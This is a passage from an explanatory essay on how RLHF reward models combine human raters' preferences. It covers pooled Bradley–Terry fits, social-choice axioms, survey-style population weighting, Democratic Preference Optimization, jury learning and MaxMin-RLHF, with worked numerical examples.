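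Average accuracy over ordinary prompts can also hide errors on a small group's labels. Suppose a group supplies 10% of the labels and differs from everyone else only on the 5% of prompts that concern it. If the reward model got every one of those labels wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by at most half a point, which is less than the 0.9-point margin on the 69.6% figure. Ouyang and colleagues call their test with new raters preliminary, and say that broader groups of users, and inputs on which people disagree, need more study.

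### What a pooled fit computes

When there are only two responses, the fitted scores can reproduce the split in the labels. With three or more they usually can't, because there are more splits to match than independent gaps between scores. The fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda count. The proof of this by Siththaranjan and colleagues also assumes that the pairs are drawn uniformly at random.

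An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows where the Borda ranking comes from. Five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Suppose the colors are responses and all five people label every pair.

| Response | Wins over the other two | Wins per person | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
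| Red | 5 over green, 2 over blue | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 over red, 3 over green | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 over red, 2 over blue | 0.4 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest where its slope with respect to each score is zero. For a response *a*, that condition is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

where *p*(*a*, *c*) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *c*. The left side is the number of wins per person that the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is the number it actually had. Now add one half to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself. Since σ(0) is one half, the left side becomes a sum over all the responses, and it is the same increasing function of *r*(*a*) whichever response *a* is. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first.

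The fitted scores give red a 58% chance of beating blue, although 60% of the people prefer blue. *Jackpot!* calls this result counterintuitive, and most people who equate fairness with majority rule would probably agree. But red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of the other 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency towards consensus could be one reason some models feel like "the safe average". In this example, pooling spares the minority the answer it likes least without anyone having to record who belongs to the minority, which seems to me the most underrated point in its favor.

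The result does depend on green, which nobody ranks first. Without it, blue beats red by three votes to two, so a developer's choice of which responses to show can decide the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who favor blue falsely put green above red, blue wins with 6 points to red's 5.

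They also found that a pooled fit ranks responses by their average benefit to people if individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the information matters a great deal to a few students and very little to the rest. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case, since a comparison does not record how much the rater cares.

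*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is more favorable, finding that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful, on average, as the best possible one if the responses in the training data come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. A mismatch between the two makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is strong theoretical support for pooling as a way to serve users on average, though the average can stay high while a small group is served badly.

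### Near ties

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses with almost equal support. If 51% of raters prefer A and 49% prefer B, the fitted scores differ by only 0.04. But a model that maximizes the score, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point, will give A every time.

The penalty softens this, as in the earlier 54 to 46 example. At β = 0.02, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving A about 88% of the time. If two raters in 100 then switched from A to B, that figure would drop to 12%. Sampling error alone could cause such a reversal. In a random sample of 1,000 people from a population split 51 to 49, the smaller side would come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

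Equal weights are not the cause, however. If a developer gives some labels more weight and the weighted total comes out at 51 to 49, training will enlarge that margin in the same way. A remedy has to change the later training step, for instance with a stronger penalty or with Kim and colleagues' proposal to give answers roughly in proportion to their support. A proportional model is not always better, though, since a user who asks the same question twice may not want two different answers.

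### Fairness conditions that the fit can break

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Researchers in the field judge voting rules by conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these conditions to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the rule ranks A above B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

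In the color example, majorities prefer blue to red, red to green and blue to green, yet the fit puts red first, which violates majority consistency. The fit does respect unanimous preferences, as Borda always does when the model can give any response any score. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee no longer holds if the reward has to be a weighted sum of a response's features. Real reward models resemble this case if we treat everything before their final layer as fixed.

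A simplified version of their construction shows how a fitted model can rank a response below one that every rater likes less. Each response has two features. Two thirds of the raters value both equally, while the other third dislike the first and ignore the second. The responses sit at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), each with a near-copy beside it. The two groups rank these three positions in opposite orders, and the fitted model compromises by putting a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and almost none on the second. The near-copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value it at 0.01, so everyone prefers it to the original, which they value at 0. But the model scores the near-copy slightly below 0, because it puts almost no weight on the second feature, where the gain makes up for the loss on the first.

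Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that comparisons between widely separated responses can dominate the loss, so a slight preference that everyone shares has little influence. They show the failure can persist with polynomial rewards and small neural networks. For weighted sums, they recover Pareto optimality in an idealized setting where the comparisons are equally long and point evenly in all directions, but majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the usual fit with a linear program that satisfies both conditions.

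None of these remedies involves group weights. Multiplying one camp's labels would change the two-thirds share in the example but not the fitting rule. It is also uncertain how much this matters in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend current practice more directly in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that RLHF does satisfy pairwise majority consistency when each comparison has at most one label, as is usual. Each pair then has a clear winner in the data, so fitting the model no longer involves balancing a narrow win against a wide one. But the majority is then just one rater's choice, and if the population splits 54 to 46, a randomly chosen rater will give the less popular answer 46% of the time. For comparisons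 with several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest training on the majority's choice, which would make blue the winner among the colors and remove the protection that Borda gave the other two people. They also find that RLHF fails a condition they call group preference matching, which is meant to ensure fairness across subgroups.

### Who is in the pool

Counting every label equally gives more influence to people who label more. A rater who labels 1,000 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who labels 100, and groups that supply more labels also have proportionally more influence. Critics can fairly object that a developer who pools labels has already set group weights through hiring, perhaps without meaning to.

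*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) provides some evidence on whose opinions reward models reflect. Elle gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned each model's scores for the possible answers into a distribution, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups from best to worst match was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and only 0.05 for citizenship. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Describing a target group in the prompt did not reliably improve the match with that group.

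These results show that reward models can match some groups better than others, but not that the makeup of the rater pool is the reason. Elle did not compare the models with the people who labeled their training data. Choosing a survey answer differs from judging a chatbot's response. A model that scored every answer nearly equally would also tend to match whichever group was most evenly divided. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

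Defenders of pooling can accept the objection and still reject weights, because a developer can change each group's share of the raters by recruiting more widely. In the example with 100 raters, where A won 54 to 46, hiring eleven more minority raters with the same pattern of preferences would make B the winner. New raters also add information, whereas weighting only counts the existing 20 minority raters' labels more heavily. Elle likewise calls for datasets with several labels per item from groups that represent the population.

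Recruiting a representative pool still requires someone to decide which population it should resemble, and the recruiter needs demographic information even if the training data omit it. A perfectly representative pool also leaves a 2% minority with 2% of the labels. Researchers have proved that a single reward can fail a minority, a result covered in the case for extra weight.

Some of the mismatch may come from the pretrained model rather than the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models differed in their values even when the source and amount of preference data were controlled. It traces the differences to the base models. Neither better recruitment nor group weights would remove such a bias on their own.

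## The case for weighting labels to match a population

When a developer pools labels, a group's influence depends on how many labels it supplied. Supporters of population weighting want the developer to set that influence deliberately, by deciding whom the model should serve and weighting the labels so that each group counts in proportion to its share of those people. Pollsters have long corrected their samples this way, because the people who answer surveys rarely resemble the public. Rater pools have the same problem. PRISM drew participants from 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, point out that over 65% of them are white and that more than 40% came from the United States and Britain.

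The approach also leaves the developer less discretion than other kinds of weighting. Someone still has to choose the target population and the attributes that define the groups, and people can object to both choices. Census figures then determine the weights, so nobody has to argue that one group deserves more influence than another.

### From population shares to weights

The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer sorts the raters into groups and gives every label from group *g* the weight

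$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where *P* is the group's share of the target population and *S* is its share of the pool. In the example with 100 raters, the minority group supplies 20% of the labels. Suppose it makes up a third of the population. Its labels then get a weight of 0.333/0.20, or 1.67, and the majority's labels get 0.667/0.80, or 0.83. Only the ratio matters, so each minority label counts twice as much as a majority label.

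| Weight of a minority label | Minority's share of total influence | Share preferring A | Reward gap, A minus B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled) | 20% | 54.0% | +0.16 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 50.0% | 0 | 97 |
| 2 | 33% | 46.7% | −0.13 | 90 |
| 5 | 56% | 34.4% | −0.64 | 56 |

When the minority's labels count double, support for A falls from 54% to 46.7% and B wins. B should win whenever the minority makes up more than about 27% of the population, so a developer using an outdated census that puts the share at 25% would still train towards A. In close cases, the population figures have to be accurate to within a few percentage points.

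In training, the weight multiplies each label's term in the loss:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_{g(i)}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g(i)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here *g*(*i*) is the group of the rater who gave label *i*. Survey statisticians use the same method when they fit models to weighted samples, as Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017) explain in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the loss as a second copy of the label.

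If some raters label more than others, *S* has to be the group's share of the labels rather than its share of the raters. Suppose the 20 minority raters work more slowly and supply only 10% of the labels. Each of their labels then needs 4.5 times the weight of a majority label to bring the group up to a third of the total weight. Before weighting the groups, the developer can also give every rater the same total weight by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its rater gave.

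Many datasets have only one label per comparison, and doubling that label's weight can't change which response won. The weight still matters because the reward model fits many similar comparisons with the same parameters, so a label with more weight has more influence on the scores of similar responses. How far that influence extends depends on which responses the model treats as similar.

### The cost in precision

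Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. By the statistician Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size, given earlier, 80 labels with weight 1 and 20 with weight 2 give the same precision as 120²/160, or 90, equally weighted labels. If the 20 labels have weight 5 instead, the effective sample size is 180²/580, or about 56.

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that all labels are equally noisy and that the weights are unrelated to the answers. Chen and colleagues note that variable weights don't always make estimates less stable, and that the problem arises when highly variable weights have little correlation with the answers. In the example, the minority is nearly unanimous, so its labels carry little noise. With the group sizes fixed, doubling the minority's weight slightly lowers the standard error of A's share, from 4.5 points to 4.2. But A's share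 of 46.7% is less than one standard error below 50%, so these 100 labels are weak evidence that the population as a whole prefers B.

Analysts also have to allow for the weights when they report margins of error. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, cites a simulation based on a New York City survey in which the true standard error for one answer was 2.2 points, but a formula that ignored the weighting gave 1.2. The weights also vary by chance from one sample to the next. In seven CBS polls with identical designs during the last week of the 1988 presidential campaign, the factor for men ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each poll happened to reach a different mix of people. A developer who collects a new batch of labels should calculate new weights for it.

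### Several attributes at once

Developers usually want to match a population on more than one attribute. Full post-stratification requires the population share of every combination of attributes, such as women over 60 with a degree, and those figures may not exist. Raking requires only the shares for each attribute separately. It adjusts the weights to match one attribute, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match.

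Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 60 women and 40 men, and 70 of the raters have degrees. The population is half women, and 40% have degrees. Adjusting for gender multiplies the women's weights by 0.83 and the men's by 1.25. Adjusting for education then lowers graduates' share of the total weight to 40%, but it raises women's share to 53%, so the procedure adjusts for gender again. After a few rounds, both shares match the population.

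| Group | Raters | Final weight | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with degrees | 40 | 0.44 | 17.6% |
| Women without degrees | 20 | 1.62 | 32.4% |
| Men with degrees | 30 | 0.75 | 22.4% |
| Men without degrees | 10 | 2.76 | 27.6% |

The effective sample size is now about 65. Raking has also matched only the two totals, without using the population share of each combination of sex and education. If women without degrees are really 28% of the population, it will overweight them.

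As a developer adds attributes, the groups soon outnumber the raters. Seven attributes with three categories each define 2,187 combinations, while PRISM has about 1,400 raters with usable preference data. Weighting cannot help a combination that has no raters. *weightflow* (Ferreira, 2026) describes survey-weighting software that issues a warning when the population contains a group that the sample lacks. A group with one or two raters is in some ways worse, because the calculation runs without a warning. If two raters in a pool of 100 belong to a group that makes up a fifth of the population, each gets a weight of 10. Those two people's preferences then determine a fifth of the training signal, and the effective sample size falls from 100 to 38.

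Survey statisticians often respond by trimming, which caps the largest weights. Capping those two raters at 3 and spreading the excess over everyone else restores the effective sample size to 92, but it cuts the group's influence from 20% to 6%. NCES's *School and Student Weight Trimming Adjustments for the 2014 Assessment*, a methods note from the American government's education statistics agency, explains that trimming introduces some bias, on the presumption that the gain in stability outweighs it. The cap can be an arbitrary multiple of the average weight, or the statistician can estimate which cap gives the smallest total error. Chen and colleagues warn that the common practice of cutting an influential case's weight to 1 tends to cause large biases. For preference labels, the direction of the bias is predictable because trimming reduces the influence of the groups that the pool most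 under-represents.

Partial pooling is a more gradual alternative. It moves every group's weight towards 1, and it moves small groups furthest because their averages are the least reliable. Gelman shows that, in a simple model, the result is approximately

$$w_g^{*} = \lambda_g \frac{P_g}{S_g} + (1 - \lambda_g), \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + \sigma_y^2 / \sigma_\theta^2}$$

where *n* is the number of raters in the group, σ_y² is the variance of answers within a group, and σ_θ² is the variance between group averages. If groups differ a lot, λ is close to 1 and the full weight survives. If they barely differ, λ is close to 0 and the method amounts to pooling.

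In the 80/20 example, σ_y² is roughly 0.25. If group averages typically vary by 10 percentage points, the minority's weight falls from 1.67 to 1.30, the majority's rises from 0.83 to 0.87, and A and B tie almost exactly. If they typically vary by 20 points, the minority's weight is 1.51 and B wins with 52%. So whether the correction reverses the result depends on how much the groups generally differ, which the developer has to estimate from other comparisons.

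Gelman adds that the right weights under this method differ from one survey question to another. If a group disagrees with everyone else about religion but not about spreadsheet formulas, its labels need adjusting only on the prompts about religion. Using a single multiplier for all of the group's labels adds noise to the spreadsheet prompts for no benefit.

Kim and colleagues prove that the comparisons limit how large each camp among the raters can be, even without a record of each rater's group. If 46% of labels favor B, for example, a camp whose members all favor B can't be larger than 46% of the pool. But these limits describe only the raters, so they can't show how far the raters differ from the public.

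### How well weighting corrects a sample

Post-stratification assumes that, within each group, the people who joined the pool would answer like the people who didn't. A 60-year-old who labels chatbot responses for money may have little in common with most 60-year-olds, and giving that person's labels more weight because of their age won't correct for the difference.

Weighting can make survey results more accurate. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, compared answers from more than 30,000 interviews in three online panels that people had joined voluntarily against 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the panels were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting on age, sex, education, race and region reduced the average error to 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter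 registration and evangelical identity helped more, but even the best procedure left an error of 6 points, removing only about 30% of the bias.

The choice of attributes mattered much more than the choice of method. On questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted, demographic weighting reduced the average error from 22.3 points to 19.4, and adding the political attributes reduced it to 10.6. More elaborate statistical methods beat raking by no more than 0.3 points on average. Raking left the same average error with 8,000 interviews as with 2,000. Developers therefore need to record attributes that predict what raters prefer, and age and gender may not be enough.

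A closer demographic match doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) studied a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollsters had picked respondents to resemble a random sample of American adults on characteristics such as gender and race. The typical state-level error in estimating Donald Trump's vote share was still 13 points, and restricting the sample to likely or confirmed voters reduced it only to 11 or 12. In Texas, the 4,222 respondents predicted Trump's share about as accurately as a random sample of 19 people would have. Kish's formula would not have revealed this bias, because it measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, not bias in who takes part.

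Pollsters can compare their estimates with the election result. Chooi used the error from 2016 to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error to 5 points. Developers have no comparable record of which responses the whole public would have preferred, so they can't easily tell whether their weights have brought them closer to the public's preferences.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, avoided this problem by simulating the raters. They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled as offensive or not, and invented a population of raters that was half strict and half lenient. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. They then deleted half of the strict labels, so each remaining one needed twice the weight of a lenient label, and they added that weight by copying each remaining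 strict label once.

A classifier trained on the copied labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on the representative data. Without the copies, the predictions were worse, and the error grew with the difference between the types. Weighting hardly changed accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet was offensive, because it seldom moved the predicted share far enough to change the answer. A developer who checks a reward model only by how often it picks the preferred response could similarly miss the effect of weighting. The method also did not improve predictions of hate speech over the full set of tweets, probably because few tweets received that label.

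The simulation shows that weighting works in principle when the developer knows the right groups. Eckman and colleagues made group membership the only source of difference between raters, and they stress that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen attributes are related to the labels. With real raters, the developer has to establish that relationship first.

A developer who starts with a representative sample can avoid much of the weighting. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 people from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey, with quotas for sex, age and education that match each country's population. They then used language models to turn each person's survey answers into pairs of chatbot responses, one in line with the person's values and one opposed to them. This gives every country a balanced panel cheaply, but the labels are a model's predictions of what people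 would choose, because the people never saw the responses.

### Democratic Preference Optimization

Sana and colleagues ran the most direct test of weighting preference labels to match a population. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, borrows from sortition, the practice of choosing decision-makers by lot. Organizers of citizens' assemblies choose a whole panel by lottery from those that meet demographic quotas.

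Many different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, so the organizers need a rule for choosing one. Sana and colleagues use LEXIMIN, an algorithm that maximizes the smallest chance of selection any person has, then the next smallest, and so on. This prevents the lottery from giving a near-zero chance to anyone who could have served. People with identical attributes also get identical chances.

The lottery gives every rater a probability of selection, which can serve as a weight. Suppose a panel of 30 has to include 10 of the pool's 20 minority raters and 20 of its 80 majority raters. Each minority rater has a 50% chance of selection and each majority rater has a 25% chance, the same two-to-one ratio as the post-stratification weights. With several attributes, weighting by the selection probabilities matches the population total for each attribute within the tolerance of the quotas, much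 as raking does.

Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. The hard panel method draws one panel and discards everyone else's labels. The soft panel method keeps all the raters and weights each by their probability of selection. If *L_i* is the average loss on rater *i*'s labels, *k* is the panel size and π_i is the rater's probability of selection, the loss for a hard panel *S* is

$$L_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in S} L_i$$

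Rater *i* is on the panel with probability π_i, so averaging over all the panels that the lottery could draw gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{hard}}(S)\big] = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i} \pi_i L_i = L_{\text{soft}}$$

The soft panel's loss therefore equals the hard panel's expected loss. Both methods average each rater's labels before adding them to the sum, so a rater who labeled 80 pairs has no more influence than one who labeled 40.

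The researchers started with the 1,394 PRISM participants who had preference data and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that met every quota to within 10% of its target had only 145 people. They turned each participant's ratings into preference pairs and used DPO to train three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained on the full pool without weights and on a subset of 230 people whom PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

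The test used a 75-clause constitution, a list of principles for AI behavior from an earlier project. About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, had proposed the principles and voted on them. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. Each trained model and the original Llama model answered every question. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question by how well they fitted the clause. It ranked each set five times, with the answers in random order.

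| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Preference pairs | Passes over the pairs | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

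The order was the same for all three model sizes. In direct comparisons at the largest size, the soft panel beat the full pool 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The hard panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time and the US subset 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's advantage over the full pool also grew with model size, from 0.04 extra rivals beaten at the smallest size to 0.08 at the largest.

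### What the soft panel's gain shows

The comparison between the soft panel and the full pool is the cleanest in the experiment, because both models were trained on the same pairs the same number of times. But the models still differed in two ways, because the soft panel first gave each rater's labels the same total influence and then weighted raters to match American demographics. The full-pool model did neither, so raters who had supplied more pairs had more influence.

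Either change could have produced the two-point gain. Limiting the influence of the most prolific raters might improve a model even if the pool matched the population. Sana and colleagues did not include the run that would separate the two effects, in which every rater has equal influence and there are no demographic weights. The additional checks in their appendix cover the judge's sensitivity to the order and length of answers, and how much training changed each model.

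Length is unlikely to explain the gain. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons overall, so the soft panel's answers would have needed to be the longer ones about 77% of the time for length alone to produce a 52% win rate.

A larger problem is that the judge was a language model, GPT-5.2, and no people checked whether its rankings matched what the American public would have chosen. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.78, but this shows only that it was consistent. It may also have ranked answers higher for being clearer or more complete, whatever values they expressed. The original Llama model had no training in conversation, so any preference training could have improved its answers in ways unrelated to representation. Scoring the same models against principles from a different country would help to distinguish a general improvement in the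 answers from a closer match to American values.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, with only 56 of its 145 members in the United States, 27 in Britain and the rest elsewhere. Sana and colleagues describe this as a practical compromise to enlarge the pool. A married British Protestant could therefore fill a place meant to represent a married American Protestant, although the two may want different things from a chatbot. If matching American values were what mattered, PRISM's US subset should have had an advantage, yet it did worse than the mostly foreign panel.

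### What explains the hard panel's lead

The hard panel's much larger gain is harder to attribute to representation. The soft panel has the same demographic targets and, on average over the lottery, the same loss, so if demographic balance were the cause, it should have gained about as much. Equal average loss doesn't guarantee equal results, because a model trained on an average of many panels need not behave like the average of many models each trained on one panel, but a lead this large still needs another explanation.

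Repetition is one possible explanation, since more passes over the same pairs can fit a model more tightly to their labels. All the models received 3,538 training updates, which amounted to two passes over the full pool's pairs but about 20 over the hard panel's. The hard panel had the most passes and finished first, and the US subset was second in both. These two datasets also changed the model's parameters more than the other two did. Repetition can't explain the soft panel's small lead over the full pool, because both had two passes.

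Sana and colleagues partly tested this by retraining with fewer updates, so that the parameters changed by about the same amount in every model. This reduced the hard panel to about 12 passes and the US subset to about 7. The hard panel's score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44, and the US subset's stayed at 2.12. At about 12 passes each, the hard panel still scored well above the US subset, so repetition can't fully explain the hard panel's lead. Repetition could still explain part of its lead over the soft panel, because nobody trained on the hard panel for only two passes.

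The other possible explanation is luck. The researchers drew a single panel, and these 145 people may have given unusually clear or careful labels, or happened to share the judge's tastes. The confidence intervals don't account for this because they reflect variation in the questions and the judge's rankings. They would be just as narrow if another panel had given the opposite result. Getting the same order at three model sizes doesn't do much to rule out luck either if all three models learned from the same people.

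Sana and colleagues suggest that the hard panel may have outperformed the US subset because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of attributes and treats similar people equally. But these are properties of the lottery, and any one panel can still leave out most of the people with a rare combination. The soft panel uses the selection probabilities directly, so it benefits from both properties more reliably, yet it performed worse than the US subset.

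An experiment could decide between these explanations with little compute by the field's standards, since each run used a single graphics processor. It would draw several panels from the lottery and several random panels of 145 without quotas, then train on each for the same number of passes. If the random panels did as well as the balanced ones, demographics would not explain the hard panel's lead.

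## The case for extra weight for affected or outvoted groups

Population weighting gives a group influence in proportion to its share of the population, even on text that concerns that group most. Some researchers think this is too little, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that the group bears the harm, as students who need aid do in the Pell Grant example. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper suggested extra weight for this reason.

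The other reason is that the same group can keep losing. A 54 to 46 defeat matters little if the losers win the next comparison, but a group with settled and unusual preferences may lose nearly every time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this a fault in the training objective itself, since it happens even when the people with the rarer preference are consistent.

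Harm to a group justifies giving its labels extra weight only on the prompts that affect it, and does so even if the group usually wins on other prompts. A group's complaint about being outvoted concerns its record across all the prompts, and can arise when little is at stake on any of them.

### Choosing a number

In the example with 100 raters, B wins once a minority label counts for more than 1.5 majority labels. If harm is the reason for the extra weight, the right weight is the ratio of what is at stake for a minority rater to what is at stake for a majority rater. Suppose each majority rater gains one unit of benefit from getting the response they prefer, and each minority rater gains *s* units. Choosing A over B gives the majority a net gain of 52 − 28 = 24 units and the minority a net loss of 16*s* units, so B does more good in total if *s* is above 1.5. A developer who sets the weight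 at 3 on these grounds is claiming that the answer matters three times as much to a minority rater. Preference labels don't show how much a choice matters, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as interviews or records of past harm.

It is harder to derive a specific weight from the fact that a group is outvoted. Suppose a majority of 80 people and a minority of 20 are each unanimous, and opposed to each other, on 100 similar prompts. The minority loses on all 100 if its labels have a weight below 4, while a weight above 4 makes the majority lose on all 100. No single weight gives the minority its proportional share of 20 prompts. Real groups are less united, so a moderate weight lets the minority win on prompts where the majority is closely divided, but these may not be the prompts the minority cares about.

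Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximize total welfare subject to a limit on how badly any person or group may fare, and derive the weights from that limit. For example, a developer might require that the minority's preferred answer appear at least 30% of the time. If the model already meets this requirement, the minority's weight stays at its ordinary level; otherwise, it rises just enough to meet it. People probably find it easier to debate how much harm is tolerable than how much extra weight a group should get.

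The method still requires a measure of how strongly people feel, and people have a reason to exaggerate if stronger feelings give them more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can remove this incentive by counting only the direction of each person's preference on each question. But this also discards the information about stakes that justified the extra weight.

### Jury learning

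In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that makes the choice of weights explicit. They used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social-media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five raters per comment. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

The system first learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. Its design comes from the recommender systems that predict which films a viewer will like, and it combines the text of the comment with what it has learned about the rater and the rater's groups. A developer then specifies characteristics such as gender, race or politics for the seats on a jury, usually 12. The system draws 100 juries at random from the raters who fit those seats and predicts every juror's rating. Each jury's score is the mean of its jurors'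 ratings, and the verdict is the median of the 100 scores. A comment counts as toxic if the verdict is 1 or more. For example, if there were only five juries and they scored 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.6, the median would be 1.1 and the comment would count as toxic. Replacing the outlying 2.6 with 1.3 would not change the median.

A group's share of the jury seats acts as its weight. If the 100 hypothetical raters supplied the jurors, a 12-seat jury with three minority seats would favor A on average, and one with four would favor B. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change of seats that reverses a verdict. It can also change the jury with the topic, for instance by keeping six seats fixed and giving the other six to women when a comment concerns the #MeToo movement. Changing the jury by topic fits the argument from harm well, because a group gains influence only on text that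 affects it.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analyzed 16 of the results. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. White raters made up 74% of the original pool, so about three quarters of the jurors were non-White. Ten moderators said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. Others mentioned a group's relevant experience or its history of marginalization.

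The form may have influenced these choices. It listed seven racial categories, and the moderators used 5.7 of them on average. A moderator who includes every category on a 12-seat jury gives each at least a twelfth of the influence, however few people belong to it.

The moderators' juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. For the kinds of people the moderators had chosen, the average error in predicting an individual's rating fell from 1.05 points to 0.62. However, some decisions would probably have changed even with the original mix of raters, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. With no change in whose ratings counted, the new model predicted the average of ten raters with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

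Group membership also improved the predictions less than the idea of a demographic jury suggests. On a general test set, the standard classifier's error was 0.90. A version of the new model that used only the raters' groups reduced it to 0.81, and the full version, which also used the raters' individual identities, reduced it to 0.61.

All of this concerns the classification of toxic comments, and Gordon and colleagues did not train a chatbot. Using a jury's verdict as a reward would be harder, because the language model would learn to produce whatever responses scored highest, including ones for which the system had wrongly predicted its jurors' opinions.

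### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took up the problem for language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result, which says that one reward model can't represent groups with different preferences. Its core is a lower limit on the distance between the reward fitted to everyone and the reward fitted to one group *u*:

$$\lVert \phi^{*} - \phi_u^{*} \rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

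Here φ* and φ_u* are the parameters of the two rewards, η_u is the group's share of the labels, and *D* is a cap on the size of the reward model's features. The remaining term, ε, measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the group's preferences and those of some comparison group, minus the largest distance between the comparison group and any of the remaining groups.

With two groups, ε is the gap between their figures. In the 80/20 example, the majority's figure is 65% and the minority's is 10%, so ε is 55 percentage points. The pooled prediction must therefore be off by 0.55 × 0.8, or 44 points, for the minority and by 0.55 × 0.2, or 11 points, for the majority. This matches the pooled figure of 54%.

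Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a language model trained on the shared reward falls short of the best possible model for the group, and that the gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The proof assumes raters who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features, unlimited labels, training with the usual KL penalty, and a group distinctive enough for ε to be above zero.

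The "impossibility" result is less damaging to pooling than its name suggests. An average of two different numbers can't equal both of them, whatever the weights, and extra weight for the minority only moves the error onto the majority. As Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge, learning a separate reward for each group doesn't remove the conflict either if everybody has to use the same model. They prove that pooling causes error and that most of it falls on small, distinctive groups, but whether those groups should bear less of it is a moral question.

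Their own answer is a max-min objective, which trains the model to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst served:
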